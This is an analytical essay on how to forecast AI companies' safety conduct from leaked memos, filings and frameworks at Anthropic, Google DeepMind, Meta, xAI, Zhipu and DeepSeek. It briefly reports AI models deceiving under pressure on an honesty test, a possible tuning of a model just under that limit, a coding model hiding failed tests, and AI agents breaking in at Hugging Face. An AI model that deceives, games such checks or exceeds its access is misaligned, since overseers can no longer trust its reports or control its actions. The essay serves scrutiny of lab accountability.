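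In informal Slack polls, employees reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Nobody at METR believed that the models were improving 12 times as fast, though a reader who saw only the polls might have concluded this.

Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to show that the two numbers may still be compatible. An AI model's capability depends on computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, making methods improve *s* times as fast takes *s*² times as much labour, or between four and nine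 times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. METR noted that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

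There is some reason to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. Evaluators are more convincing when they reach a conclusion they didn't expect. METR could also disclose where a redaction affected its findings, so readers at least know which conclusions they can't check.

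The stock-market filing was the last of these sources to show clearly whether Anthropic had met the threshold in its scaling policy. Under the policy in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes *or expects* progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, judged that the company had already crossed it. Four days later Anthropic told investors that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the behaviour of its current models. Zinner adds that this can be consistent with the report on Mythos 5.2 from the day before the filing, because the report covers only one model.

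Investors can sue over misstatements in the filing, which makes the determination more credible. But Anthropic gave no estimate of the acceleration and phrased its claims as expectations, which are hard to prove wrong. METR's assessment was the most informative for outsiders because it included a number, a range and an account of what was missing. The August report usefully raised the issue almost three months earlier, although its public wording made the threshold seem further away than Anthropic privately thought it was.

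Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.0, the company's plans for this stage include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports reviewed by outside experts. Version 3.0 requires a delay only in the two situations described in the appendix. The 2023 pledge, which might have led people to expect a pause after the November announcement, was no longer in force.

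### What the company spends and gives up

The stock-market filing shows more about who controls Anthropic's resources than about how much goes to safety. Mowshowitz mentions no safety budget in his summary of it, but he explains that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission. Amodei's memos therefore come from one of the people who will decide how those resources are used. The scaling policy puts an officer in charge of overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but it sets no amount, and McCandlish, who holds the post, is also a founder.

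Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing. One would expect this in a document for investors, so its tone is poor evidence of what the founders believe. The filing's account of strategy is more useful. Anthropic describes a plan to have AI improve AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

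In September 2026, by contrast, Amodei had called in a public essay for the industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, and both follow the reasoning in the Gulf message and version 3.0. Anthropic's finances also make it unlikely that the company would slow down first, though a reader of the essay alone might have expected it to. Its commitments to buy compute are roughly six times the money it has available, so a long pause would leave it paying for chips without the revenue from new models that was supposed to cover them.

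In August, however, Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, an internal system that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, then its best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company wasn't slowing development more broadly. Keeping Model 2 private would be strong evidence of restraint if Anthropic had otherwise meant to sell it. But labs build many models that they never intend to sell, and Anthropic discussed this one in the context of its standard research process. Anthropic disabled Mythos for all users for two weeks in June because of US export controls, so that interruption shouldn't count as voluntary caution either.

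Anthropic has also kept at least one dated promise. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting such flaws. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October. The company graded its own work, so an outside check would make this more convincing. Still, the goal was specific enough that failure would have been embarrassing, and it took research effort that could have gone elsewhere.

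Even so, in September Anthropic's head of alignment research, while still employed there, wrote publicly under his own name that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But he may not be the one who decides when to slow down, and the same is true of the anonymous employees who told Mills in November that they feared executives would put profits first.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded to those fears in a statement to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The word "may" makes that last claim untestable. More concretely, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, to allow more time for security on a recent model.

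A delay at that stage would be better evidence of priorities than withholding a finished product, because it could leave expensive chips idle and push back everything that follows. But the spokesperson was responding to an article about employees' fears and had a strong incentive to choose the most favourable example. Mills's article doesn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted. Most labs would have accepted a delay of three days, but over three months Anthropic would have lost a large part of its lead. The company's next risk report would be a natural place to publish the dates.

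## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of its safety framework and revised its AI principles, which set out what it will and won't use AI for. At the end of the month Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, sent an internal memo to the Google DeepMind researchers who build Gemini, the company's main AI model.

### Brin's memo and the safety framework

*The New York Times* first reported the memo, and The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* printed it in full. Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google could win if it would "turbocharge our efforts". He called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and recommended coming to the office at least every weekday. He ended by complaining that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and said the company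 "can't keep building nanny products".

The memo is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. As The Verge pointed out, Brin had no formal role beyond his board seat, and Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind. As a founder, Brin could expect people to listen, but he was encouraging researchers, not setting their budget. He also gave no figure for the filters, so a forecaster would have to choose a measure, such as the share of harmless requests that Gemini refuses. Removing filters that block harmless questions would not make the model more dangerous.

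Brin's remarks about programming bear more directly on the safety framework. He told the researchers that code mattered most because AGI "will happen with takeoff", when AI improves itself. Three weeks earlier, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had listed nearly the same ability as a threshold for severe risk. A model would reach it if it sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate.

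Brin was therefore asking for something the framework warns about, but he wasn't asking anyone to break it. Google had recommended stronger security for a model past the threshold, and had never promised not to build one. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, drops the example of doubling and defines the threshold as progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic kept a factor of two in its own policy, which gave METR something to measure.

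Google DeepMind also weakened its language about pausing.

| Version | Date | What happens if safeguards aren't ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Google's response "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | The section on responses no longer mentions a hold |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in version 3.0 |

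The first version was looser than a flat commitment to pause, because it already offered an alternative to stopping. The later versions still require an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a dangerous model to the public. But since version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), reviewers may count other companies' weak safeguards in favour of a release. If similar models with few protections are already available, the added risk from Google's model "is likely low". The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind among the companies that weakened their pause pledges, and finds it unclear which body there could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

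Other parts of the framework became stricter. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe, and requires reviewers' approval for some risky uses of models inside the company.

The first two versions of the framework were public, and the change from "would" to "may" between them came before Brin's memo. Anyone who compared them could have predicted that the pause language would get weaker, as it had by September 2025. Someone who read the leaked memo in March might have made the same prediction.

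Version 3.0 also required Google to reassess a model that gained "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the article, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.

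A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this model, which would mean that customers had used the model for seven days before the report came out. This is a reasonable inference, but even if it's correct, Google may have kept its word, because it had promised to assess the model, not to publish the assessment before releasing the model, and it said it had run extra tests.

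In April, Google DeepMind narrowed the clause. Under version 3.1, a stronger model needs a full reassessment only if the company also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The change would make a release like Deep Think easier to defend.

### The Pentagon agreement

Google wrote its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised not to pursue weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both promises when it revised the principles in February 2025.

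Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the change, didn't mention weapons or surveillance. In it, Google introduced "three core tenets" and said it would assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed".

Google gave employees a franker answer at an all-hands meeting in Paris that month. Asked why the section had been removed, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that the "strict prohibitions" of 2018 "don't jibe well with the more nuanced conversations that we're having now". NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has ‘all the ingredients'* quotes the remark from leaked audio. Walker had worked on the revision with Hassabis, and a listener could reasonably have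 concluded from his answer that Google wanted to consider work that the old rules excluded.

In January 2026 Hassabis told staff that DeepMind was "leaning more" into defence and national security work, according to a Claw Times summary of a *Business Insider* report. On 27 April Google signed an agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Executives' remarks to staff were a better guide to the agreement than the public claim that nothing had changed. The deleted promises were at least as good a guide, because a company has little reason to delete a prohibition it expects to follow.

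Google's public position is that AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Its contract with the Pentagon includes similar language, but Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that experts think the wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told her that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. He thought OpenAI's contract gave firmer protection against some kinds of surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text.

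A Google spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of firms supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google took the same position internally, telling employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

The most detailed inside account comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind over the agreement. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), senior managers kept telling him in March that the leadership cared about the issue and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal, and he wrote a memo that month explaining why he thought they would. He cited Google's record of giving way when less was at stake, its government contracts, its antitrust cases and the weakening of its AI principles. He also knew that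 the Pentagon had given AI contractors until 8 July to accept such terms.

Turner was right, and most of his evidence was available to outsiders. The managers may have believed what they told him, but they were reassuring a worried colleague. Turner doesn't say whether any of them could have stopped the deal. He is also the only source for these conversations, and he wrote his account after he knew the outcome.

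Turner had tried to change that outcome by drafting a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body. He messaged it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never gave him an assessment. He acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason he didn't know about. He left without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he wasn't helping a new employer by criticising the old one. But he had spent months campaigning against the deal, and his essay is meant to persuade.

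Employees knew little about the agreement. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly announced that it was negotiating or had signed, and Turner learned of the signing from a group chat outside work. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but many others apparently hadn't heard of it. When a company tells its staff this little, a leaked memo may be no more informative than a press release.

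Google still turned down some military work under its looser principles. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The public learned of this only in April. Outsiders who counted only the contracts Google signed would have missed this withdrawal, and perhaps others.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman, and chief scientist Jeff Dean left to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner had urged him to use his influence against the deal. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge by leaving, but notes that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Forecasts based on what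 Hassabis told staff in January now need to be checked against the views of whoever controls the budget.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), by Horwitz, describes a leaked Meta manual of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. It permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

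The document passes most of the tests of provenance. Meta confirmed its authenticity, and the text records approval by the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Its readers were the people who would apply it. It is also specific. For example, it suggests answering a request to show the singer Taylor Swift topless with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. A manual like this is easier to turn into a forecast than a memo about priorities, although it states that the permitted answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

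Meta also discouraged leaks. Six months earlier, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told an all-hands meeting that the company had fired more than 20 people within a couple of weeks for leaking. "We just fire those people," he said, in a remark soon leaked to The Verge. The penalties make the manual stronger evidence.

Meta publicly presented itself as protecting children, and Wang and colleagues had credited it with working with child-safety organisations. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that the company's policies "prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors". He called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also admitted enforcement had been inconsistent.

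The manual was a better guide than Meta's public policy to what its chatbots did, even if Stone is right that the passages contradicted another policy, and even if some of the people who approved the manual hadn't read every page. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that the chatbots flirted or engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, which readers of the public policy would not have expected.

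Meta removed the passages on romantic conversations with children from the leaked rules in August 2025, after Reuters sent questions and before it published its article. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after publication. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit the AI characters they could use.

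This makes the manual hard to score. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that in July 2025 two people forecast whether Meta's written rules would still allow romantic conversations with children on 1 September. One, who had seen the manual, said 95%, and the other, who had read only the public policy, said 10%. Meta had deleted the passages by then, so their Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.01, and the second person appears to be the better forecaster despite knowing less about Meta's rules.

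One remedy is to score the document against what the company did before anyone outside asked about it. Another is to look at passages that caused less outrage. Stone said Meta hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had raised. Under the manual, a chatbot could still write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or a false story about a public figure's health if it labelled the story untrue. A forecast that Meta would keep these rules after the reporter's questions would have been correct when the article came out. Meta declined to share the revised manual, so outsiders have to test the chatbots to find out what it permits now.

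The evidence for Meta is better on other risks. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute raised Meta's grade from D to D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth. The institute credited Meta with a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks and a fuller safety framework that includes provisions on losing control of AI. But it listed Meta among the four companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta had said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk.

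Meta's best grade in the index was a C− for its safety framework. It got a D− for current harms, an area that includes safety incidents and user privacy. Meta has improved, but most in what it has written down. The improvement is also little evidence of how Meta handles chatbots and children, because a framework for catastrophic risks doesn't cover them.

### xAI's honesty limit and its safety staff

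Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. His alarm may well have been sincere, but it was not a reliable sign that he would hold back from developing AI himself.

xAI's risk framework is a better document to test because it contained a number. xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, but the draft it produced that month consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late. In that version, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether an AI model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

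One week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, the company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. She objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do. Her objection is sound, since a coding model that hides a failed test can do damage before anyone notices. xAI could have exempted coding models in the framework a week earlier, when it must already have been close to releasing one.

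A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That could be a coincidence, or xAI may have trained or selected the model to get under the limit. Either way, outsiders could check whether xAI's models met the limit because it was a number. The limit did not stop the first release, but xAI had to explain itself, which it would not have had to do if it had only promised "appropriate" honesty.

The size of xAI's safety team is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and lowered the company's grade from D to F. It also found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision, which fits what happened with Grok Code Fast 1. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, which gave it a chance to correct the record.

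A lack of evidence for a safety team is informative if a real team would probably have left some. Suppose that 80% of labs with a substantial safety team leave visible signs of it, such as research papers and named leaders, compared with 5% of labs without one. Finding no signs is then 4.75 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.20) if a lab has no such team. A reader who first put the chance that xAI lacks one at 50% would now put it at 83%. These percentages are invented, and secrecy would weaken the inference. Ignoring the survey doesn't set xAI apart, because three other companies did the same.

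### Conduct and compliance need separate forecasts

These companies could do much of what their internal documents suggested without clearly breaking a public promise. Google's contract with the Pentagon is compatible with principles that call only for "appropriate human oversight". Meta's manual allowed conversations that most parents would call sexualised, but a lawyer could argue that a chatbot is not an adult and that "romantic" is not "sexualized". Stone didn't make that argument. xAI had the most difficulty because it had published a number and had to argue that the number covered fewer models than readers thought.

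OpenAI has also relied on loose wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. By Gallagher's account, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework, then argued that the framework was ambiguously worded and required that standard only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside analysts concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

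It therefore helps to forecast separately what a company will do and whether anyone will be able to prove that it broke its pledge. Internal documents and commercial pressure are more useful for predicting conduct, while the pledge's wording matters more for predicting a provable breach. Investors and prospective employees mostly need to know about conduct, but a regulator enforcing California's law has to prove a breach, and companies know this when they draft their frameworks. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with that law and kept its more detailed scaling policy voluntary.

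SpaceX, now listed in place of xAI, has promised to set up a team by 31 December 2026 to monitor its models. The team will be a good test of the company's safety intentions. A reader might reasonably estimate an 85% chance that the company announces a team on time and a 15% chance that the team can stop a release of Grok.

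## Chinese labs: staff letters, investor remarks and industry commitments

Employees leaked the most revealing documents from Google and Meta. The founder of Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, made his largest safety promise in a staff letter that reached the press the same evening.

### Tang Jie's letter

Tang Jie, a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University, addressed his letter of 11 July 2026 to everyone at Zhipu and to "partners who care about the future of AI". The technology news site 36Kr (36氪) published the full Chinese text in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). It is therefore an open internal letter, although Hong Kong's The Standard called it an internal memo.

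Tang had reason to appeal to investors. Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong in January, and some of its early shareholders became free to sell on 8 July. 钛媒体's *巨浪已来，还是压力已至* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, called the letter very typical communication with the capital markets. Two days after the letter, Zhipu announced that it had completed a HK$31.4 billion sale of new shares, according to Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). Buyers in such sales normally commit several days before completion, so the letter probably didn't persuade them. But Tang still had other investors to win over, because Zhipu also planned to raise 15 billion yuan on a mainland Chinese exchange.

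In the letter, Tang announced a two-year "Touch High" plan, under which Zhipu would pursue AGI instead of quick revenue. The plan has four priorities. The first is long tasks, with models that remember their work over a whole project and can break a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of steps. The second is a society of specialised AI agents that debate, check each other's code and divide up resources. The third is "fully self training", in which AI would create training data by competing against itself and would rewrite its own code in a secure sandbox, so that progress no longer depended on the speed of human engineers. The fourth is safety, which Tang said he most wanted to stress.

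He rejected adding safety patches to a finished model and wanted human ethics, social norms and Chinese law built into the model's values. He also promised a large investment in *mechanistic interpretability*, research that traces how a model's artificial neurons produce its decisions. He wrote that work on superintelligence and work on aligning it must advance together.

Tang presented self-training as a goal, though it is close to the ability that Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat as a danger threshold in their frameworks. Apart from the sandbox, he mentioned no safeguard specific to self-training and no condition under which Zhipu would slow down. He also wrote that speed matters most in the era of large models. The letter as a whole therefore gives reason to expect that Zhipu will push hard on the research that makes safety work urgent, whatever it spends on safety.

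### How much Tang promised

The Chinese phrase for the interpretability investment is 百亿级资源, or "resources on the order of ten billion", which is easy to mistranslate as "tens of billions". The phrase gives only a magnitude, so Zhipu could probably spend 8 billion or 15 billion and say it had kept its word. Tang didn't name a currency, though yuan is the natural reading. He also gave no period for this sum, since the two years apply to the plan as a whole. "Resources" could include chips Zhipu already owns and the time of people it already employs.

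*“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (可杨, 2026), a report for the *National Business Daily*, gives Zhipu's 2025 revenue as 724 million yuan, its research and development spending as 3.18 billion yuan, and its net loss as 4.718 billion yuan. Ten billion yuan is almost 14 times that revenue and just over three times the research spending. The company is growing fast, and 36氪 reports that its platform for selling model access had reached 1.7 billion yuan in annualised revenue by March 2026. Ten billion would still be about six years of revenue at that rate.

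| Period over which Zhipu spends 10 billion yuan | Spending per year | Share of its entire 2025 research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 billion | 314% |
| 2 years | 5 billion | 157% |
| 5 years | 2 billion | 63% |
| 10 years | 1 billion | 31% |

Spending the money over two years fits the plan best, but it is hard to believe because it would mean spending 5 billion yuan a year on interpretability. Even if that were a fifth of Zhipu's research budget, a very large share, the whole budget would have to reach 25 billion yuan a year, about eight times its 2025 level. If the money went on salaries, it would employ 5,000 researchers at a hypothetical average of 1 million yuan each. The only safety headcount Zhipu gave the Future of Life Institute in 2026 was "10+", for a team that works on product safety.

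Zhipu could probably afford it. At roughly 0.9 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar, ten billion yuan is about a third of what the company raised in July. But it also has other major uses for its money. 可杨 reports that the mainland listing would mainly fund a general-purpose foundation model and the sales platform, and Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) describes the proceeds as funding for Zhipu's pursuit of AGI. Zhipu could count interpretability as part of its foundation-model work, so these plans don't contradict the letter, but outsiders might never see the interpretability spending reported separately.

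### Checking the promise

To test the letter, a forecaster has to supply the details Tang left out. One possible forecast is "By 11 July 2028, Zhipu will have spent at least 10 billion yuan on interpretability research." On the arithmetic above, a reader might give this a 5% chance. The same reader might give a 60% chance to a weaker forecast, that by then Zhipu will have a named interpretability team that has published at least five papers. Missing the weaker target would be good evidence that Tang hadn't kept his promise, but meeting it wouldn't show that he had, because a lab could do so for a tiny fraction of the money.

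Zhipu's accounts will be of limited help. Its results for the first half of 2026 cover the months before the letter. Its full-year results, due by the end of March 2027 under Hong Kong's listing rules, will include almost six months of the plan, but companies usually divide research spending into categories such as salaries and computing, not by research topic. A steep rise in the total could easily come from a larger model in GLM, the company's main series.

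A published safety framework would be better evidence of Zhipu's intentions, and it would cost far less than ten billion yuan. Zhipu promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024 but is not among the twelve companies in METR's comparison of these frameworks, so publishing one after the letter would be a real change.

In an earlier letter on 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu's shares began trading, Tang promised that the company would return fully to foundation-model research, with a new model, GLM-5, and a new unit called X-Lab for exploratory work. Zhipu had released GLM-5 by May, as 网易's *智谱创始人唐杰透露:原生多模态模型将在数月内上线* shows. In June it was advertising jobs at X-Lab, two of them in robotics, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026).

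Tang kept his word in January, but readers hardly needed the letter to predict GLM-5's release. Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 the previous July, and a company that sells models will normally build another. If someone who had read the letter gave a 95% chance of GLM-5 appearing by the end of May, and someone who hadn't gave 85%, their Brier scores would be 0.003 and 0.023. Both forecasts would be very good, and the letter would have made almost no difference.

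Interpretability research doesn't bring in customers in the same way, and it may compete with the next GLM for chips. The January letter is therefore a reason to take Tang's first three priorities seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of whether he will fund the fourth.

### Open release as a safety policy

In July, Tang also claimed that safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technical barriers. Consistent with this, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download the model, change it and sell products based on it.

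The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face gave Tang's argument some support. Defenders used GLM-5.2 after an American company's model refused to help them, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, observations by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) from that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* gives the usual reply, that nobody can recall or patch a model once other people have downloaded it, and that anyone with the weights and a modest budget can strip out its safeguards.

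Whichever side is right, open release is poor evidence of Zhipu's intentions. Free models have won the company users around the world, so it would probably release them even if Tang cared only about sales.

Tang may not have the final say either, so even a forecaster who trusts him completely should allow for the government overruling him. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Lab leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing weights. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the labs may not have been told yet, that officials may disagree among themselves, or that the limits may be narrower than a general ban.

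### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

A transcript of a four-hour closed meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, circulated in China in mid-2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text or the recent financing round he discusses in it. Liang expected the next version of DeepSeek's model around the end of June, so the meeting probably took place in May or June. The host asked the audience not to pass on figures such as the number of chips, so Liang may have spoken more freely than Tang wrote, but he was speaking to people whose money he had taken or hoped to take. Parts of the text are garbled, and in some of them it is hard to tell which model he means.

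When Liang discussed resources, he talked mostly about chips. He put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He thought resources were the only important gap between DeepSeek and the American labs, and said he would happily spend all the company's money on chips within six months. But he doubted he could, because there were so few to buy. He said that spending 20 billion, presumably yuan, by the end of the year would be a superb result for the purchasing department.

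If Liang was right about the shortage, Tang's ten billion looks even less likely. It is half the most Liang hoped to spend on chips for all of DeepSeek's work, and Zhipu would be spending it on a single field of safety research.

Neither Liang nor the investors mention AI safety in the transcript. Liang came closest when answering a question about *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. He called them a product problem that better training could reduce, but not a priority.

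Liang did talk at length about AGI, which he described as a staircase. Models had learned to reason step by step, and in 2026 they were learning to act as agents. Next would come continual learning, which would let a model pick up a job over two months, as a new employee does. After that, a model could develop its own successor, and robots would come last. He said DeepSeek builds its models primarily to be useful to itself, because that is the fastest way to build the next one. This is much the same ambition as Tang's self-training. Liang expected the change to be gradual and mentioned no safeguards.

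How much a reader should infer from four hours without a word about safety depends on how often founders of careful and careless labs would raise the subject at such a meeting. Suppose 70% of founders of careful labs would, and 30% of founders of careless ones. Silence is then 2.3 times as likely at a careless lab, which raises a 50% estimate that the lab is careless to 70%. These figures are invented, and the one for careful labs may be too high, because investors chose many of the topics and a founder who cares about safety may not volunteer it to people who are asking about revenue.

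Liang's description of how DeepSeek works is also a reason not to rely too much on budgets. He said that assigned projects should take up no more than half of an employee's time, and that people can spend the rest on whatever they think matters. He regarded continual learning as the next big problem, but nobody had to allocate resources to it because at this stage it needed ideas and very few chips. Some safety research could go on in the same way without appearing in a budget. One allocation he did mention was that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data.

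Job adverts match parts of the transcript. Liang said that DeepSeek needed no sales staff to sell access to its models, and Wu and colleagues found only one sales job among its 47 postings in June. He had no interest in video generation and put robots last in his sequence of steps, and they found no DeepSeek jobs in either field. He also said that the company builds its own computing clusters, and it was advertising for someone to work at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These matches make the transcript more believable, though a forger could have read the same adverts.

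Liang's prediction that DeepSeek's strongest model would be open too is the easiest of his remarks to test. It fails if DeepSeek starts selling access to a model that is stronger than any it lets people download. Liang saw no benefit in keeping the model closed because DeepSeek sets its prices so that a machine pays for itself in about ten months, and he was sure that no outside company running the same model could profitably match those prices. Graylin and colleagues likewise report that DeepSeek intends to keep releasing its weights. They also describe the company as partly state-owned, so the government may have additional ways to change the plan.

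### Industry pledges and legal duties

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and study the risks of advanced AI. Many of these promises resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023, and they are just as vague about money and staff.

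The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is little help in checking these promises, because Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer its survey and Zhipu gave the size of only one team. These gaps are weaker evidence about Chinese labs than they would be about a company that publishes most of its policies in English, because a Chinese lab may have a safety team it has never described to foreigners.

Chinese law makes the commitments harder to interpret. Regulators already require security assessments of generative AI, and their 2023 rules concentrate on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive content. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and in discussions of AI it has more often meant public safety and social stability than the risk of losing control of an AI system. A company that checks its chatbot for forbidden political content can therefore truthfully report that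 it carries out safety tests. It would have to do this even without a pledge, so keeping the pledge reveals almost nothing about its priorities. Tang's plan to build national law into Zhipu's models is weak evidence for the same reason.

In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. The labs were largely unconcerned about loss of control. This is hard to reconcile with Tang's letter, published only days before the conference. Zhipu may be an exception, or Tang may have written for readers who wanted to hear about safety. The finding is based on conversations with unnamed people, so it can't establish what any one company is doing.

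Several of these people argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because labs that are short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. Their companies want the chips, so they had an obvious motive to say this. But if they are right, testing is one of the first things to suffer when chips are scarce, and Liang's remarks suggest the shortage will last for years. A forecaster could reasonably give this awkward admission more weight than a signature on the 2024 commitments.

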